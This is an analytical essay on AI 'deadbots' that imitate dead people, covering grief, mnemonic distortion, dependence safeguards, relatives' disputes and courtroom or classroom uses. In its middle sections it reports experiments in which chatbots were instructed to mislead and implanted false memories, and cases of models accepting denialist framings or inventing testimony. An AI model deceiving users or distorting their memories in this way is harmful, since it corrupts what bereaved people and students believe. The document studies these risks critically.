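The closest clinical evidence that *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* cites is on the empty-chair exercise, which several studies have found to reduce symptoms of complicated grief. This evidence doesn't transfer easily to deadbots. In the exercise, a therapist is present and the patient also speaks for the dead person, so every answer comes from the patient's own memories and hopes. A deadbot can produce an answer nobody wanted, as Angel's did. Therapists also avoid such exercises with some patients, including people with delusions or severe traumatic stress, whereas anyone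 can open a chatbot.

Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos argue that deadbots are neither inherently good nor inherently bad for mourning. They describe some users who avoid facing the loss and others who use the conversation to examine what the dead person meant to them. They draw on 10 press reports and 15 interviews with people who imagined using a deadbot in 2040, so their evidence illustrates the two patterns but doesn't show how common either is.

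### Mnemonic distortion

In November 2026 the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward named the problem that the scarf raises "mnemonic distortion". Her paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, which SmarterArticles quotes, defines it as a harm in which a deadbot's false portrayals of someone enter the user's memories of that person.

The mechanism starts with what Ward calls boundary conflation. A deadbot's replies mix things the dead person wrote, guesses about what they would have thought, and inventions, all in the same voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Because most of it matches what you know, you trust the parts that are new to you. If the biographer made some of those up without marking them, you will come away with a false picture of the author. Similarly, a deadbot's familiar turns of phrase lead bereaved people to trust the parts of its replies that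 are new to them.

Ward adds that people overestimate how accurate language models are and credit a source that answers back with more ability than one that doesn't, and that grief can impair thinking. She also argues that users who want only a feeling of closeness are still at risk. Someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will come away with a belief about his opinions, whatever their reason for asking.

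Memories of the dead can be unreliable even without deadbots. In Scientific American's *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, a memory scientist writes that she has no reason to trust her memories of a dead loved one more than her other memories. Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive and that a sibling's version of events can change one's own, but she argues that deadbots add a particular kind of risk because the user didn't write the new material and can't easily check it. This seems right. A brother who misremembers a holiday was at least there, and his sister can ask him how he knows. A model has no memory of the holiday, so asking it again only produces more text.

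Ward thinks the risk depends on design, so a deadbot that kept quotations visibly separate from invented material would avoid much of it. Her argument shows how distortion could happen, but not how often it does. The closest evidence on frequency comes from experiments on people who weren't grieving.

### The false-memory experiments

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested whether a chatbot could slip false details into people's memory of something they had just read. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who has spent some 50 years studying false memories, was one of the team. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, sets out the procedure. Each of 180 people read one article, about an election in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated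 task, the researchers split them at random into five groups of 36:

- One group did nothing further.
- Two groups read an AI summary of the article, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other.
- Two groups discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other.

Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the article. The group that had talked to the misleading chatbot "remembered" the most false points and the fewest real ones. According to a blog post, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the group that did nothing. They were also less confident about the things they remembered correctly. The misleading summary had a much smaller effect than the chatbot, and Hedrih reports that the summary's effect could have been chance.

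An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. According to the MIT Media Lab, 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions, five of them misleading. Some answered on a form and others talked to a language-model chatbot. The chatbot produced over three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the form. People who talked to the chatbot were misled in 36.4% of their responses, and their number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

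The comparison with the form is more useful because it suggests that the conversation added something beyond the misleading questions. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) gives the example of a participant who accepted that the robbers in the video had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. The chatbot confirmed the false detail, repeated it and explained why it mattered. A deadbot that agrees warmly with whatever a mourner half-remembers would reinforce mistakes in much the same way.

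We can't infer a rate for deadbots from these results. In the 2025 experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to mislead, whereas a deadbot invents things by accident and perhaps less often. The participants had no personal connection to the articles and answered almost immediately. Mourners know the person who died far better than a participant knows Thai politics after reading one page, and they sometimes catch the error. Nolan's deadbot described a camping trip from her childhood, and she got angry with it because she was sure the trip had never happened.

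Other differences suggest the effect could be larger in grief. A mourner may talk for months to a deadbot whose voice she trusts, about events nobody else witnessed. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* cites earlier work in which repeated suggestions made false memories more likely. The danger is probably greatest for things the mourner doesn't know herself, such as a parent's youth, her own early childhood or opinions the dead person never shared, and least for events she remembers vividly.

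The MIT Media Lab describes a third experiment, also with 200 people, in which those who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals. A service that animates an old family photograph may therefore change what people remember about the day it was taken, even if nobody in the video speaks.

### Children

Neither of the two interview studies provides evidence about children. Manning and colleagues accepted only adults, and Li and Lan's youngest participant was 17. She had spent a month talking to a deadbot of a celebrity she admired.

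The mechanism Ward describes is another reason to worry about Sam, the eight-year-old in the Paren't story. An adult who loses a parent can check a deadbot against decades of memories, but Sam has perhaps four or five years of them, and they will fade. If he talks to the deadbot every day until he is 12, much of what he believes about his mother could come from it. He would have no way to tell later which beliefs came from her and which from the deadbot, and his father could correct only the errors he happened to hear.

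It would be safer for John to play Anna's own recordings to Sam and talk to him about them. Sam would still have her voice and her stories, and everything he learned about her would be something she had said.

### Commercial pressure and sudden changes

A company that charges by the month earns most from customers who never cancel. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos quote Justin Harrison, the founder of the deadbot service You, Only Virtual, promising "the complete and total eradication of grief". If grieving involves learning to live without someone, a product that spares people from having to learn this could also keep them subscribed indefinitely.

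*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* responds that drug companies also profit from dependence, and that society regulates medicines without banning them. The comparison is partly fair, but new medicines have to pass trials, and doctors decide who gets the dangerous ones. Deadbots have neither control, so for now the comparison is a reason not to sell them directly to the newly bereaved. It supports the paper's narrower proposal to use them in therapy if trials show that they help.

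General chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao complicate this. ByteDance may not know which characters are based on somebody's dead mother, and it has no special reason to make those characters hard to leave, beyond its ordinary reasons to keep people talking. It will also update its model to suit its other users, which may change the character overnight.

Users of Replika, a companion app, went through something like this in 2023. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier made the deadbot of her friend Roman. That February, around the time Italy's data protection authority acted against the app, the company stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users said that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and some described their reaction as grief. In March the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. ChatGPT users protested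 in a similar way in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew its GPT-4o model. Some said they had lost a friend, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days.

Most of these people were not mourning anyone beforehand. A bereaved user would lose the imitation after already losing the person, and would have less reason to treat the change as a software update. The man in the Colorado study decided "that's not him anymore" after a single wrong greeting. A new model could change every greeting at once for someone who has talked to a deadbot daily for a year. Researchers have not studied how updates or closures affect deadbot users, so it is unknown how badly that would hurt.

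### Safeguards against dependence

Nobody seems to have tested any of the following measures on bereaved users, so the case for each rests on how it works and what users have said.

**Session limits** reduce the time a user spends with the deadbot, which can help if it is crowding out friends, sleep or work. The Colorado sessions suggest that a cap needn't remove the benefit, since 20 minutes was enough for one participant to feel closure. Cutting a user off in the middle of a painful exchange could do harm, so the software should give a warning and let the user finish. Limits don't prevent a single terrible reply, such as the one Angel received. They are also easy to evade, because the person who most wants to continue can open another chatbot and paste in the same description.

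A deadbot with **no memory between conversations** starts afresh each time. Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggested this for museum duplicates to make attachment less likely. In a deadbot, it would also stop the software from bringing up an invented detail, such as a scarf, again the next week and making it more familiar by repetition. The deadbot also couldn't follow the user's life as if the dead person were still watching it. Some users would find the forgetting cruel. A woman who tells her mother's deadbot that she is pregnant, and has to tell it again the next day, may feel that her mother has dementia. The measure therefore suits occasional remembrance better than daily conversation, which may be a reason to adopt it.

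The rule of **no questions to the user** also comes from Kozlovski and Makhortykh. Questions prompt replies, which keep the conversation going. They can also help a false claim pass unnoticed. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?* gives an example from the 2025 experiment, in which the chatbot mentioned a false rumour and immediately asked what the participant thought about the wider issue. But one of the lines that most moved a participant in the Colorado study was a question: "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" Banning only questions designed to prolong a session, such as asking the user to stay a little longer, would keep most of the protection and more of the comfort.

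**Age limits** have the best justification of the seven, because children can check little of what a deadbot tells them and nobody knows much about the effects. But they are hard to enforce. A dedicated service can verify a customer's age, but a teenager can build a deadbot on the general chatbot she already uses for homework. Developers of general chatbots would have to make them detect when a young user asks for an imitation of a dead relative and decline, preferably kindly and with a suggestion of whom to talk to.

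**Crisis referral** means the software recognises signs of danger and directs the user to human help. Deadbots need it more than most chatbots because a common expression of grief can also be a warning sign. If a man writes that he wants to be with his wife again, a model that stays in character might answer that she is waiting for him. The software should instead drop the imitation and tell him, in a neutral voice, how to reach someone. It will miss some cases and interrupt some people who were only sad. Missing a case is much more serious, so developers should accept many false alarms. Both interview studies gave participants information about support, and in the Colorado study a person checked every message before it appeared. Those participants felt comforted, but they had protection that a consumer service may not offer.

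**Pausing** lets users switch the deadbot off for a while without deleting it. This fits the dual-process model well, because someone can put the loss aside for a month and deal with the rest of life, knowing that the deadbot will still be there. A pause is also an informal test, since a user who can't get through a week of it has good reason to tell a doctor. The company should stop charging and messaging users during a pause, or they won't get a real break. Pausing relies on the user's judgement, though, and helps least when dependence has already weakened that judgement.

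*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* describes one form of **planned ending**, "soft goodbyes", in which a patient talks to a deadbot early in grief and then less and less often, under a therapist's guidance. A commercial service could offer something similar by agreeing on a review date at the start, gradually reducing the conversations and letting the user choose how the last one goes. Afterwards, the user would keep the original letters and recordings, stored separately from anything the model wrote. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the story, Bianca wanted roughly this from MaNana, but the company had never considered it.

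It is harder to say whether everyone should have to stop using their deadbots. Continuing bonds theory gives no reason to set an end date for a widow who uses one only on her husband's birthday, just as nobody sets a date after which she must stop visiting his grave. Forcing her to delete it might feel like losing him again. A compulsory review is easier to defend. The service could ask how much she uses the deadbot and what she has stopped doing since she began, and a person with no stake in the subscription should read her answers.

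Every service needs a plan for closing, because a company can fail while its customers still depend on it. The plan should include several months' notice, a final conversation for those who want one, and the return of everything the family supplied. A company that sells twenty-year contracts, as Stay does, should also set aside the money to carry out the plan.

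## What can relatives do about a duplicate they did not make?

In October 2025 Zelda Williams, the daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father (Fortune, 2025). She made the appeal on Instagram, according to *AI ‘Resurrections’ of Robin Williams and Tupac Ignite Ethical Debate* (Ticong, 2025). Session limits or a planned ending could not have helped her, because she wasn't using a deadbot and other people were making the videos and sending them to her.

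### How a duplicate reaches people who never use it

Unwanted encounters can also come from friends and companies. Spitale and Germani imagine a friend who surprises someone with a deadbot, and a company that builds one without asking and then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. The worst encounters probably involve people who feared the dead person, such as a woman who comes across an AI version of the man who abused her. Close families can also treat talking to a deadbot as a test of loyalty. Some relatives may ask why the others never talk to Dad's deadbot, while the others find it disrespectful to do so.

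A deadbot can also expose relatives' private lives, because family records are rarely about one person. Suppose a son uploads ten years of messages from his mother, including what she told him about his sister's divorce. The deadbot may repeat this to a cousin, and the sister may not know that the deadbot exists. Zhang Kunyuan, a 20-year-old in China, paid 30 yuan for a video in which her dead grandmother reads a script Zhang wrote. She kept it from her other relatives because she thought they might disapprove, according to The World of Chinese's *What Booming AI Revival Services Mean for China’s Relationship to Death* (2024).

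Relatives also disagree about who speaks for the dead. In October 2025 a Chinese tea company advertised its products with an AI video of Zhang Tianfu, a celebrated tea expert who had died in 2017. Press reports collected in the OECD's *AI-Generated Video of Deceased Tea Expert Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2025) show that his son had authorised the video, but his widow strongly opposed it and the family considered legal action. The son's consent gave the company some basis for saying that the family had agreed, even though the widow had not.

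Relatives sometimes object to a duplicate that the dead person had permitted. Scott Adams, who drew the comic strip *Dilbert*, said on a podcast in 2021 that anyone had his "explicit permission" to make an AI version of him after his death. He didn't mind if it said new things, as long as they were compatible with what he might have said (Tangalakis-Lippert, 2026, *The battle over Scott Adams' AI afterlife*). He died in January 2026, and two brothers who were fans soon launched a podcast series with an "AI Scott Adams". His family called it "deeply disturbing" and asked the brothers to stop (Raicu, *Consent and Consequences*).

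### The Qiao Renliang videos

The relatives of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor also known as Kimi, suffered several of these harms at once. Qiao, his parents' only son, took his own life in 2016 after severe depression, which untrue media reports and online abuse may have made worse, according to Lu in *Father of dead China singer blasts blogger’s digital version of late son*.

In March 2024, AI videos of Qiao Renliang and other dead celebrities spread on Chinese short-video platforms. Some opened with "Hello everyone, I'm Kimi, Qiao Renliang, and I haven't really left", as quoted in Asia News Network's *AI ‘resurrection’ of dead stars raises ethical, legal concerns* (2024). In one clip, the AI version of him addressed his parents as well as his fans and claimed to be living peacefully elsewhere, CGTN (2026) reports. Clips like these follow a script, so they are not strictly digital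 duplicates, which act without someone directing each word, but the difference would matter little to parents who hear their son's voice greeting them.

His father, Qiao Kangqiang, heard about the videos from a family member, according to Shine's *Growing controversy of reviving celebrities with AI*. On 16 March he told reporters that nobody had asked the family's permission, that the videos were like rubbing salt on their wounds, and that the platforms should take them down. Although he had gone to the press to protect his family's grief, the coverage brought it to a far larger public, and by the end of the month a topic on the social network Weibo tagged "Qiao's father" had more than 240 million views.

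The videos of Qiao then came down, but Shine found plenty of similar clips of other dead stars still online. Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm that every platform had removed the Qiao videos, or that anyone had stopped people from uploading them again.

Many of the people who posted such clips of dead celebrities used them as free samples for videos they sold. A video of 30 to 60 seconds cost between 80 and 600 yuan (about $11 to $83), and some creators took orders or recruited apprentices, according to *Chinese Boom in AI-Generated Clips of Dead, Living Stars May Be Illegal* (Chen and Zheng, 2024). One team charged people 980 yuan to become agents, who bought videos at 60% off the team's list prices and kept the difference when they resold them.

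Other families objected. Relatives of the actor Godfrey Gao threatened to sue. In late March, a lawyer for the singer Coco Lee's family gave platforms and video makers seven days to remove AI videos of her. The lawyer said the spread of the videos had disrupted the family's life and harmed her mother, who was already grieving.

Qiao Kangqiang objected that strangers had used his son's likeness without asking and had reopened the family's loss in public. An AI label would not have addressed that objection, because he already knew that the man in the video was not his son. Most viewers probably weren't fooled either. Fans commenting on such videos asked for more AI clips of their favourite stars, and creators who sold AI revivals had good reason to say how they made them, since a label could advertise their service.

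Labels help relatives who don't know they are looking at a duplicate. CGTN describes an 80-year-old woman in Shandong whose son had died in a car accident. Her family feared that the news would harm her weak heart, so they hired a technician, Zhang Zewei, who made video calls to her using her son's face and voice. She asked when he was coming home. A label would have revealed what her family was hiding. Qiao's father already knew everything a label could have shown him, and he needed someone with the power to remove the videos to listen to him.

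### What outsiders can find out from 93 services

Shi and DiFranzo examined whether someone in his position could find such a person. They searched the web, app stores, product directories and academic papers for services that recreate or commemorate the dead, and for tools that could supply a voice or personality for a recreation. They stopped when further searches found no new services that met their criteria, and last checked on 30 April 2026. One coder then read each service's public pages, including its terms, privacy policy, help pages and prices, and recorded what the service disclosed about topics such as consent, complaints and deletion.

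The 93 systems fall into three groups. The 53 human systems are 29 services that recreate dead people and 24 static memorial sites. Another 17 systems commemorate or imitate dead pets. The remaining 23, called "adjacent", are 17 persona or companion platforms and 6 voice, image or video tools. Adjacent systems don't have to be related to death, but someone could use them to help make a deadbot.

The coder marked a topic as "thin" if the information was missing, ambiguous or generic, or if the process depended on what the person making the request could work out or supply. A thin entry means an outsider can't confidently reconstruct how the service would handle the matter, though the service may still have a process.

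| Systems | Thin on consent or authority | Thin on objection or redress | Thin on deletion or export | Thin on source grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 human | 51 | 49 | 45 | 19 |
| 17 companion-animal | 17 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 23 adjacent | 14 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| All 93 | 82 | 82 | 77 | 44 |

The two figures of 82 count different things. For objections, 12 of the 82 systems gave only an email address, and the rest had a generic report form or no visible route. For consent, 65 systems either relied on the uploader's word or left it unclear how they checked with the person represented. The consent figure reaches 82 only when it includes systems that don't explain what happens if relatives or carers disagree. That stricter test is the right one for relatives, because a service can check a dying man's identity thoroughly and still have no plan for a dispute among his children.

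Deletion and export options affect how easily relatives can settle a dispute over a duplicate. Only 15 systems offered a clear way to export what users had uploaded. If a father's recordings exist only inside his deadbot, a relative who would otherwise agree to close it has good reason to refuse.

A person's consent to being duplicated may not settle who has authority over the duplicate. This problem is easier to see with pets. A dog can't consent, so the decision belongs to the people who cared for it, and they may disagree. If two people raised a dog, one might upload photographs of it and have the duplicate send messages in the first person, while the other likes the photographs and hates the messages. None of the 17 companion-animal systems came with an explanation of how it would handle such a disagreement.

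Only one person coded the pages behind these counts, so it is unclear how often a second coder would have disagreed. Leaving out the 20 systems that the coder rated with low confidence barely changes the proportions. Of the remaining 73, 64 (88%) were thin on consent, the same share as in the full set. But this check can't show whether the coder was consistently too strict. The searches relied mainly on English terms and pages, so the audit reveals little about the Chinese market that produced the Qiao videos. Shi and DiFranzo also opened no accounts and filed no complaints, so they can't say how any service treats a relative who writes in.

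Shi and DiFranzo argue that explaining safeguards to customers at sign-up is not enough, because relatives often can't get that far and are sure to see only the provider's public pages. This argument is convincing for complaints but weaker for consent, because a service might reasonably show its records only to people with a connection to the dead person.

### A right to be heard

Shi and DiFranzo explain the gaps with an idea they call relational authority, in which authority over a duplicate is spread among several parties and shifts over time. These parties include the person represented, relatives, people who appear in the records, the provider and those who encounter the result. Services, however, tend to check permission only once, when someone uploads the material. A daughter may have every right to keep her father's voicemails, less right to use a model to generate new sentences in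 his voice, and less still to post the result publicly. Each step affects more people, and her original permission may not cover it.

If authority is shared, relatives need a way to use their part of it. The proposal is to give them standing, a recognised right to object and have the objection reviewed. A person would have standing if the duplicate uses their data, their likeness, or records they shared, if they have a family or estate role, or if someone has directly exposed them to the duplicate. The provider would then have to accept the objection for review, preserve the disputed material, say on what authority the duplicate exists, and explain its decision.

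A veto would go further, because the objector's refusal would end the matter. Lin, Huang and Jiang (2026) reported a case for the *Fuzhou Evening News* that shows the difference, though it didn't involve AI. An elderly woman surnamed Pan had sued her three children for support, and her younger son paid only after she applied to have the judgment enforced. She died in September 2025. Her elder son didn't tell his brother about the funeral arrangements, and the brother sued him for emotional damages. The elder son presented a video in which their mother said she didn't want her younger son to come and mourn her.

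The court accepted that the younger son had an interest in mourning his mother and that his brother's silence had affected it. He had standing, but the court dismissed his claim because of his own conduct and his mother's wishes. He still learned where she was buried, because his brother told him during the case, after the judge had explained the law.

Adams's relatives should have standing in the same sense. His permission is strong evidence against their objections, but they may know whether he changed his mind after 2021, or may be able to show that the podcast has him say things he wouldn't have said. Standing would require someone to consider their evidence without letting them override a wish he had stated in public, as a veto would.

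### Two siblings and one deadbot

Suppose a woman named Ruth dies without leaving instructions, and her son, Tom, uses a commercial service to make a deadbot of her. He uploads her voicemails, family photographs and the family's group chat. He finds talking to the deadbot comforting and sends his cousins a link. One cousin later mentions to Tom's sister, Helen, that "your mum" was worried about Helen's debts. Helen had told only her mother and Tom about them. Helen wants the service to delete the deadbot.

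She first needs a complaint form that works without an account. The service should ask what she objects to and how she is connected to the deadbot. A few of her own messages from the group chat would be enough to show that the service holds her data, so it needn't demand family documents. The service should then tell Tom about the complaint, invite his reply and give them both a date for a decision.

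Next, the service has to decide what to pause under a temporary hold. It should disable the cousins' link at once, because each new conversation could spread Helen's secret further. Tom can keep his Sunday conversations in the meantime, since they reveal nothing he doesn't already know. The platform should pause a public video such as Qiao's entirely, because strangers can copy it within minutes. Every hold needs a time limit, or a spiteful relative could shut down a deadbot for good just by complaining repeatedly.

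Before anyone changes anything, the service saves a sealed copy of the uploaded material, the deadbot's instructions and settings, and the cousins' conversations with it. Otherwise Tom could delete the messages about the debts and deny they ever existed. The copy is full of private material, so only the reviewer should open it, and the service should destroy it after the last appeal.

The reviewer shouldn't be Tom, or an employee whose bonus depends on subscriptions like his. The main questions are what Ruth would have wanted, whose records the deadbot uses, who can talk to it, and whether the harm could be dealt with without deleting it. Tom has lost his mother too, and the deadbot helps him. Helen's strongest claim concerns her own messages and finances, which neither Tom nor Ruth had any right to make public. She has a weaker claim to decide whether Tom may talk to an imitation of their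 mother in private.

A fair decision would probably let Tom keep the deadbot for himself. The service would close the link permanently and remove Helen's messages, the photographs of her and everything about her debts. If Ruth had left a note refusing any duplicate, Tom should not be allowed to keep the deadbot, but he would get back the original recordings and photographs.

The difficulty of selective removal depends on how the deadbot works. If it looks up passages in an archive, the service can delete the relevant ones and any summaries it has made of them. If the service fine-tuned a model on the group chat, Helen's messages have influenced the model's parameters, and the surest remedy is to fine-tune the original model again without them. Tom may also have mentioned the debts in his own conversations, so the service should check the deadbot's saved memory. Before telling Helen that the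 job is done, the service should ask the deadbot about her money in several ways.

Either sibling should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the first decision. For example, Helen might find a letter in which their mother called such duplicates ghoulish, or Tom might show that a photograph the service removed was his own. The duplicate keeps running during the appeal, without the disputed material.

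Helen may still hate that the deadbot exists, and no procedure can spare her that without taking the deadbot away from Tom. Nobody seems to have tested whether a process like this works. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that researchers send standardised complaints to many services and record what evidence each one demands, whether it pauses the disputed material, how long it takes and what it finally does.

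### Who should have the last word

The dispute comes out differently depending on who decides it.

| Who decides | What happens to Ruth's deadbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Tom keeps all of it | The person Helen complains about judges the complaint |
| Estate | The executor chooses | The executor may be Tom or Helen |
| Whole family, unanimously | Helen's refusal ends it | One relative can block everyone else |
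| Independent reviewer | Tom keeps a smaller, private version | It takes time, and the reviewer never met Ruth |

When a service has no plan for disagreements, the account holder controls the duplicate by default. This is quick and works well as long as nobody objects. But it gives a stranger with a dead singer's interviews the same power as a son with his mother's voicemails.

An estate gives the service one person to deal with, who is likely to know about any instructions the dead person left. Spitale and Germani include oversight by the family or estate among their conditions for an acceptable deadbot. But this leaves open which family member should have that oversight, and Zhang Tianfu's son and widow were both family. An executor's job also usually ends once the property has been distributed, while a deadbot may run for decades.

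In Legal Daily's report on the Zhang case, two Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether relatives' unanimous consent is enough for commercial use of a duplicate. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University suggests that if the dead person made no arrangement, a company should need the consent of every close relative. Wang Qi of Beihang University says only the dead person could have authorised commercial use. He would let relatives use a duplicate only for remembrance, and would not let them open a conversational one to the public. Either rule would have let Zhang's widow stop the advertisement, unless Zhang had approved it himself.

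Requiring unanimous consent suits advertising because a refusal costs only money. In private mourning it can be cruel. Zhang Kunyuan would have needed permission from the very relatives she was afraid to tell, and an estranged uncle could have refused out of spite. Someone would also have to decide who counts as close. Wang compares the problem to disputes over a dead person's remains or ashes, in which ordinary friends generally have no say. The comparison supports excluding fans, but it doesn't help much with Tom and Helen, because only one of them can keep the urn, whereas Tom can have a deadbot that leaves Helen out.

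Independent review is the only one of the four that can reliably find that kind of compromise, but it would be excessive for every deadbot a grieving person makes at home. A sensible arrangement would use different rules for different purposes. Account holders would control private deadbots unless someone with standing complained, and a reviewer would decide the complaint. Commercial use would need the dead person's own permission or, failing that, the agreement of all close relatives. Estates would pass on instructions and receive notices but would not rule on disputes involving the executor.

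All of this requires a provider to complain to. Chen says that China's current rules work fairly well on large platforms, but that regulators lack effective tools for dealing with the many individuals and small developers. If Tom had pasted the group chat into a general chatbot, the company that runs it might not know Ruth's deadbot existed. Helen might then have to rely on persuading Tom.

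## How can a duplicate mislead an audience, and which safeguards work?

Tom and Helen can compare anything Ruth's deadbot says with decades of their own memories. A pupil who questions a chatbot of a historical figure never met that person, and a judge who watches a video of a dead man probably never met him either. An audience like this can make three different mistakes:

- Mistaken identity: people take the duplicate for the real person, as Robin and Steve did when scammers played them the cloned voices of Steve's parents.
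- False attribution: people know that a machine is talking, but take extrapolated speech for something the person really said.
- Borrowed authority: people give a claim more weight than it deserves because a familiar or sympathetic figure seems to be making it.

Each of these can happen without the others. A museum visitor may know that a Holocaust survivor has died and still believe that a sentence spoken by her duplicate comes from her testimony. Another may know that software composed the sentence and still find it harder to doubt in her voice than on a printed panel. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider mistaken identity a fairly minor concern for duplicates of Holocaust survivors, because most of the survivors will have died and people will meet the duplicates in museums and classrooms. They think it matters more that people can tell faithful testimony from newly generated sentences.

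### Anne Frank and Heinrich Himmler in the classroom

In 2025 a chatbot of Anne Frank, made for schools, drew criticism after a user published replies that avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. The replies suggested learning from the past "instead of focusing on blame" and included a question about how history could help to build a more tolerant world.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh point out that a teacher might reasonably stress the lessons of the Holocaust over blame, as long as nobody plays down who was responsible. That would be a fair defence of a teacher, but the chatbot attributed the sentiment to Frank, who couldn't have written about her own death. Her diary stops in August 1944, three days before her arrest, and she died in Bergen-Belsen early the next year. Any first-person answer about her death is therefore extrapolated speech, even if it correctly blames the Nazis.

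A pupil who reads the reply probably knows that Frank is dead, but may well conclude that Frank was too noble to blame anyone. The pupil may also find it awkward to disagree, since it seems presumptuous to be angrier about a murder than the victim was.

A 2023 chatbot imitated Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. When someone asked about his legacy, it expressed regret and said, "my actions went much further than I intended." Kozlovski and Makhortykh object that the reply assumes knowledge of what Himmler intended and portrays him as a negligent leader rather than an active perpetrator. The reply also contradicts the speech Himmler gave in Posen in October 1943, when he told SS officers that exterminating the Jews was a glorious page in their history.

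Few pupils will sympathise with Himmler, but they may still believe his duplicate's reply because people usually know their own intentions best. A pupil who has learned to value first-hand accounts may treat "I intended" as evidence, though a historian who made the same claim in a textbook would have to cite a source.

Today's models are much better than those of 2023 and might avoid this mistake, but a developer would still have to decide what the duplicate should say. A faithful duplicate of Himmler would give pupils fluent Nazi propaganda in the first person, while changing his views would falsify history. For perpetrators, a narrator who quotes and explains their speeches is probably better than a duplicate.

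### Invented witnesses and flattened accounts

Most research on how AI describes atrocities has tested general language models, but it is relevant to duplicates because a duplicate's answers depend on the underlying model. Kozlovski and Makhortykh cite work from 2023 in which chatbots invented historical figures and eyewitness testimonies about the Holocaust, even when not explicitly asked to.

A later audit, *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial* (Zucker, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025), tested whether five models (Claude, GPT, Llama, Mixtral and Gemini) go along with common denialist claims. The questions concerned the Holocaust, the Cambodian genocide, the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda and the Holodomor, the famine of 1932–33 in Soviet Ukraine. The team asked about each atrocity in English and in one other relevant language, such as Khmer for Cambodia, which makes 40 combinations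 of model, atrocity and language.

The models generally answered accurately about the Holocaust. On less documented cases such as Cambodia, they answered inconsistently and were more likely to accept a denialist framing. The team links the difference to the amount of training data. Newer models are probably more accurate about Cambodia, but they are still likely to be more accurate about the Holocaust. A museum that gets good results with a duplicate of a Holocaust survivor shouldn't assume that the same software will work as well for a duplicate of a Khmer Rouge survivor.

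Denialist questions often contain a false premise, such as "Why do survivors exaggerate the number of deaths?" A model trained to be helpful may offer reasons, which implies that the premise is true. If the model is running a duplicate of a victim, the audience will hear what sounds like a victim admitting that survivors exaggerate.

A duplicate can also distort history without saying anything false, by drifting towards the most common version of events. Eva Kor's forgiveness could disappear in this way. Kozlovski and Makhortykh see a greater danger for people who left no testimony. They discuss Let Them Speak, a project by Gabor Mihaly Toth that groups similar fragments of survivors' testimonies to represent what the dead went through. Generative AI could go further and produce duplicates of victims who died, but it would have to base their words on survivors' accounts, in what they call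 a "memory loop".

Those accounts can't fill the gap, because nobody who went through a gas chamber's last minutes lived to describe them. Also, if five such duplicates described a camp in the same way because the model had drawn on the same few testimonies for all of them, a visitor might wrongly think that five witnesses agreed.

Invented details could also help Holocaust deniers, who can use an obvious error in a duplicate to cast doubt on real survivors. According to Kozlovski and Makhortykh, many historians hesitated to use survivors' accounts in the first decade after the war, and attitudes changed largely because of Adolf Eichmann's trial in the 1960s.

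### Christopher Pelkey's statement in court

On 1 May 2025 a judge in Phoenix, Arizona, sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for fatally shooting Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, reports that ten people spoke on Pelkey's behalf and nearly 50 sent written statements. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, also played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. The video isn't strictly a digital duplicate, because Wales, rather than a model, extrapolated what Pelkey might have said and wrote the script. The audience could still make the same three mistakes.

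Everyone in the room knew that Pelkey was dead, and the figure began by explaining that it was a version of him "recreated through AI", so they could hardly have mistaken it for him. The figure also called the video a true representation of who he was, said that he believed in forgiveness, and told Horcasitas that "in another life, we probably could have been friends".

Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video, called it genuine, and said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas reflected the character he had heard about that day. According to KVIA, he told the family, "I heard the forgiveness." He then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), citing the later appeal ruling, reports that the prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

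At a Harvard event described in *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026), Wales said that she had deliberately avoided having her brother, Chris Pelkey, forgive Horcasitas because she didn't know whether he would have done so. She had written a general statement about forgiveness, but the judge took it to mean that Pelkey forgave Horcasitas. The judge's conclusion therefore rested on his own inference from Wales's guess at what her brother would have said. If Wales had presented the words as her own opinion, the judge could have asked her whether she thought Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas, which he couldn't ask a video.

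On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected at the hearing, so the three judges looked only for fundamental error, which they found. They held that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own views. "No disclaimer could cure that error," they wrote. The judges accepted the real footage of Pelkey that Wales had included in the same video. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the problem was that the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim.

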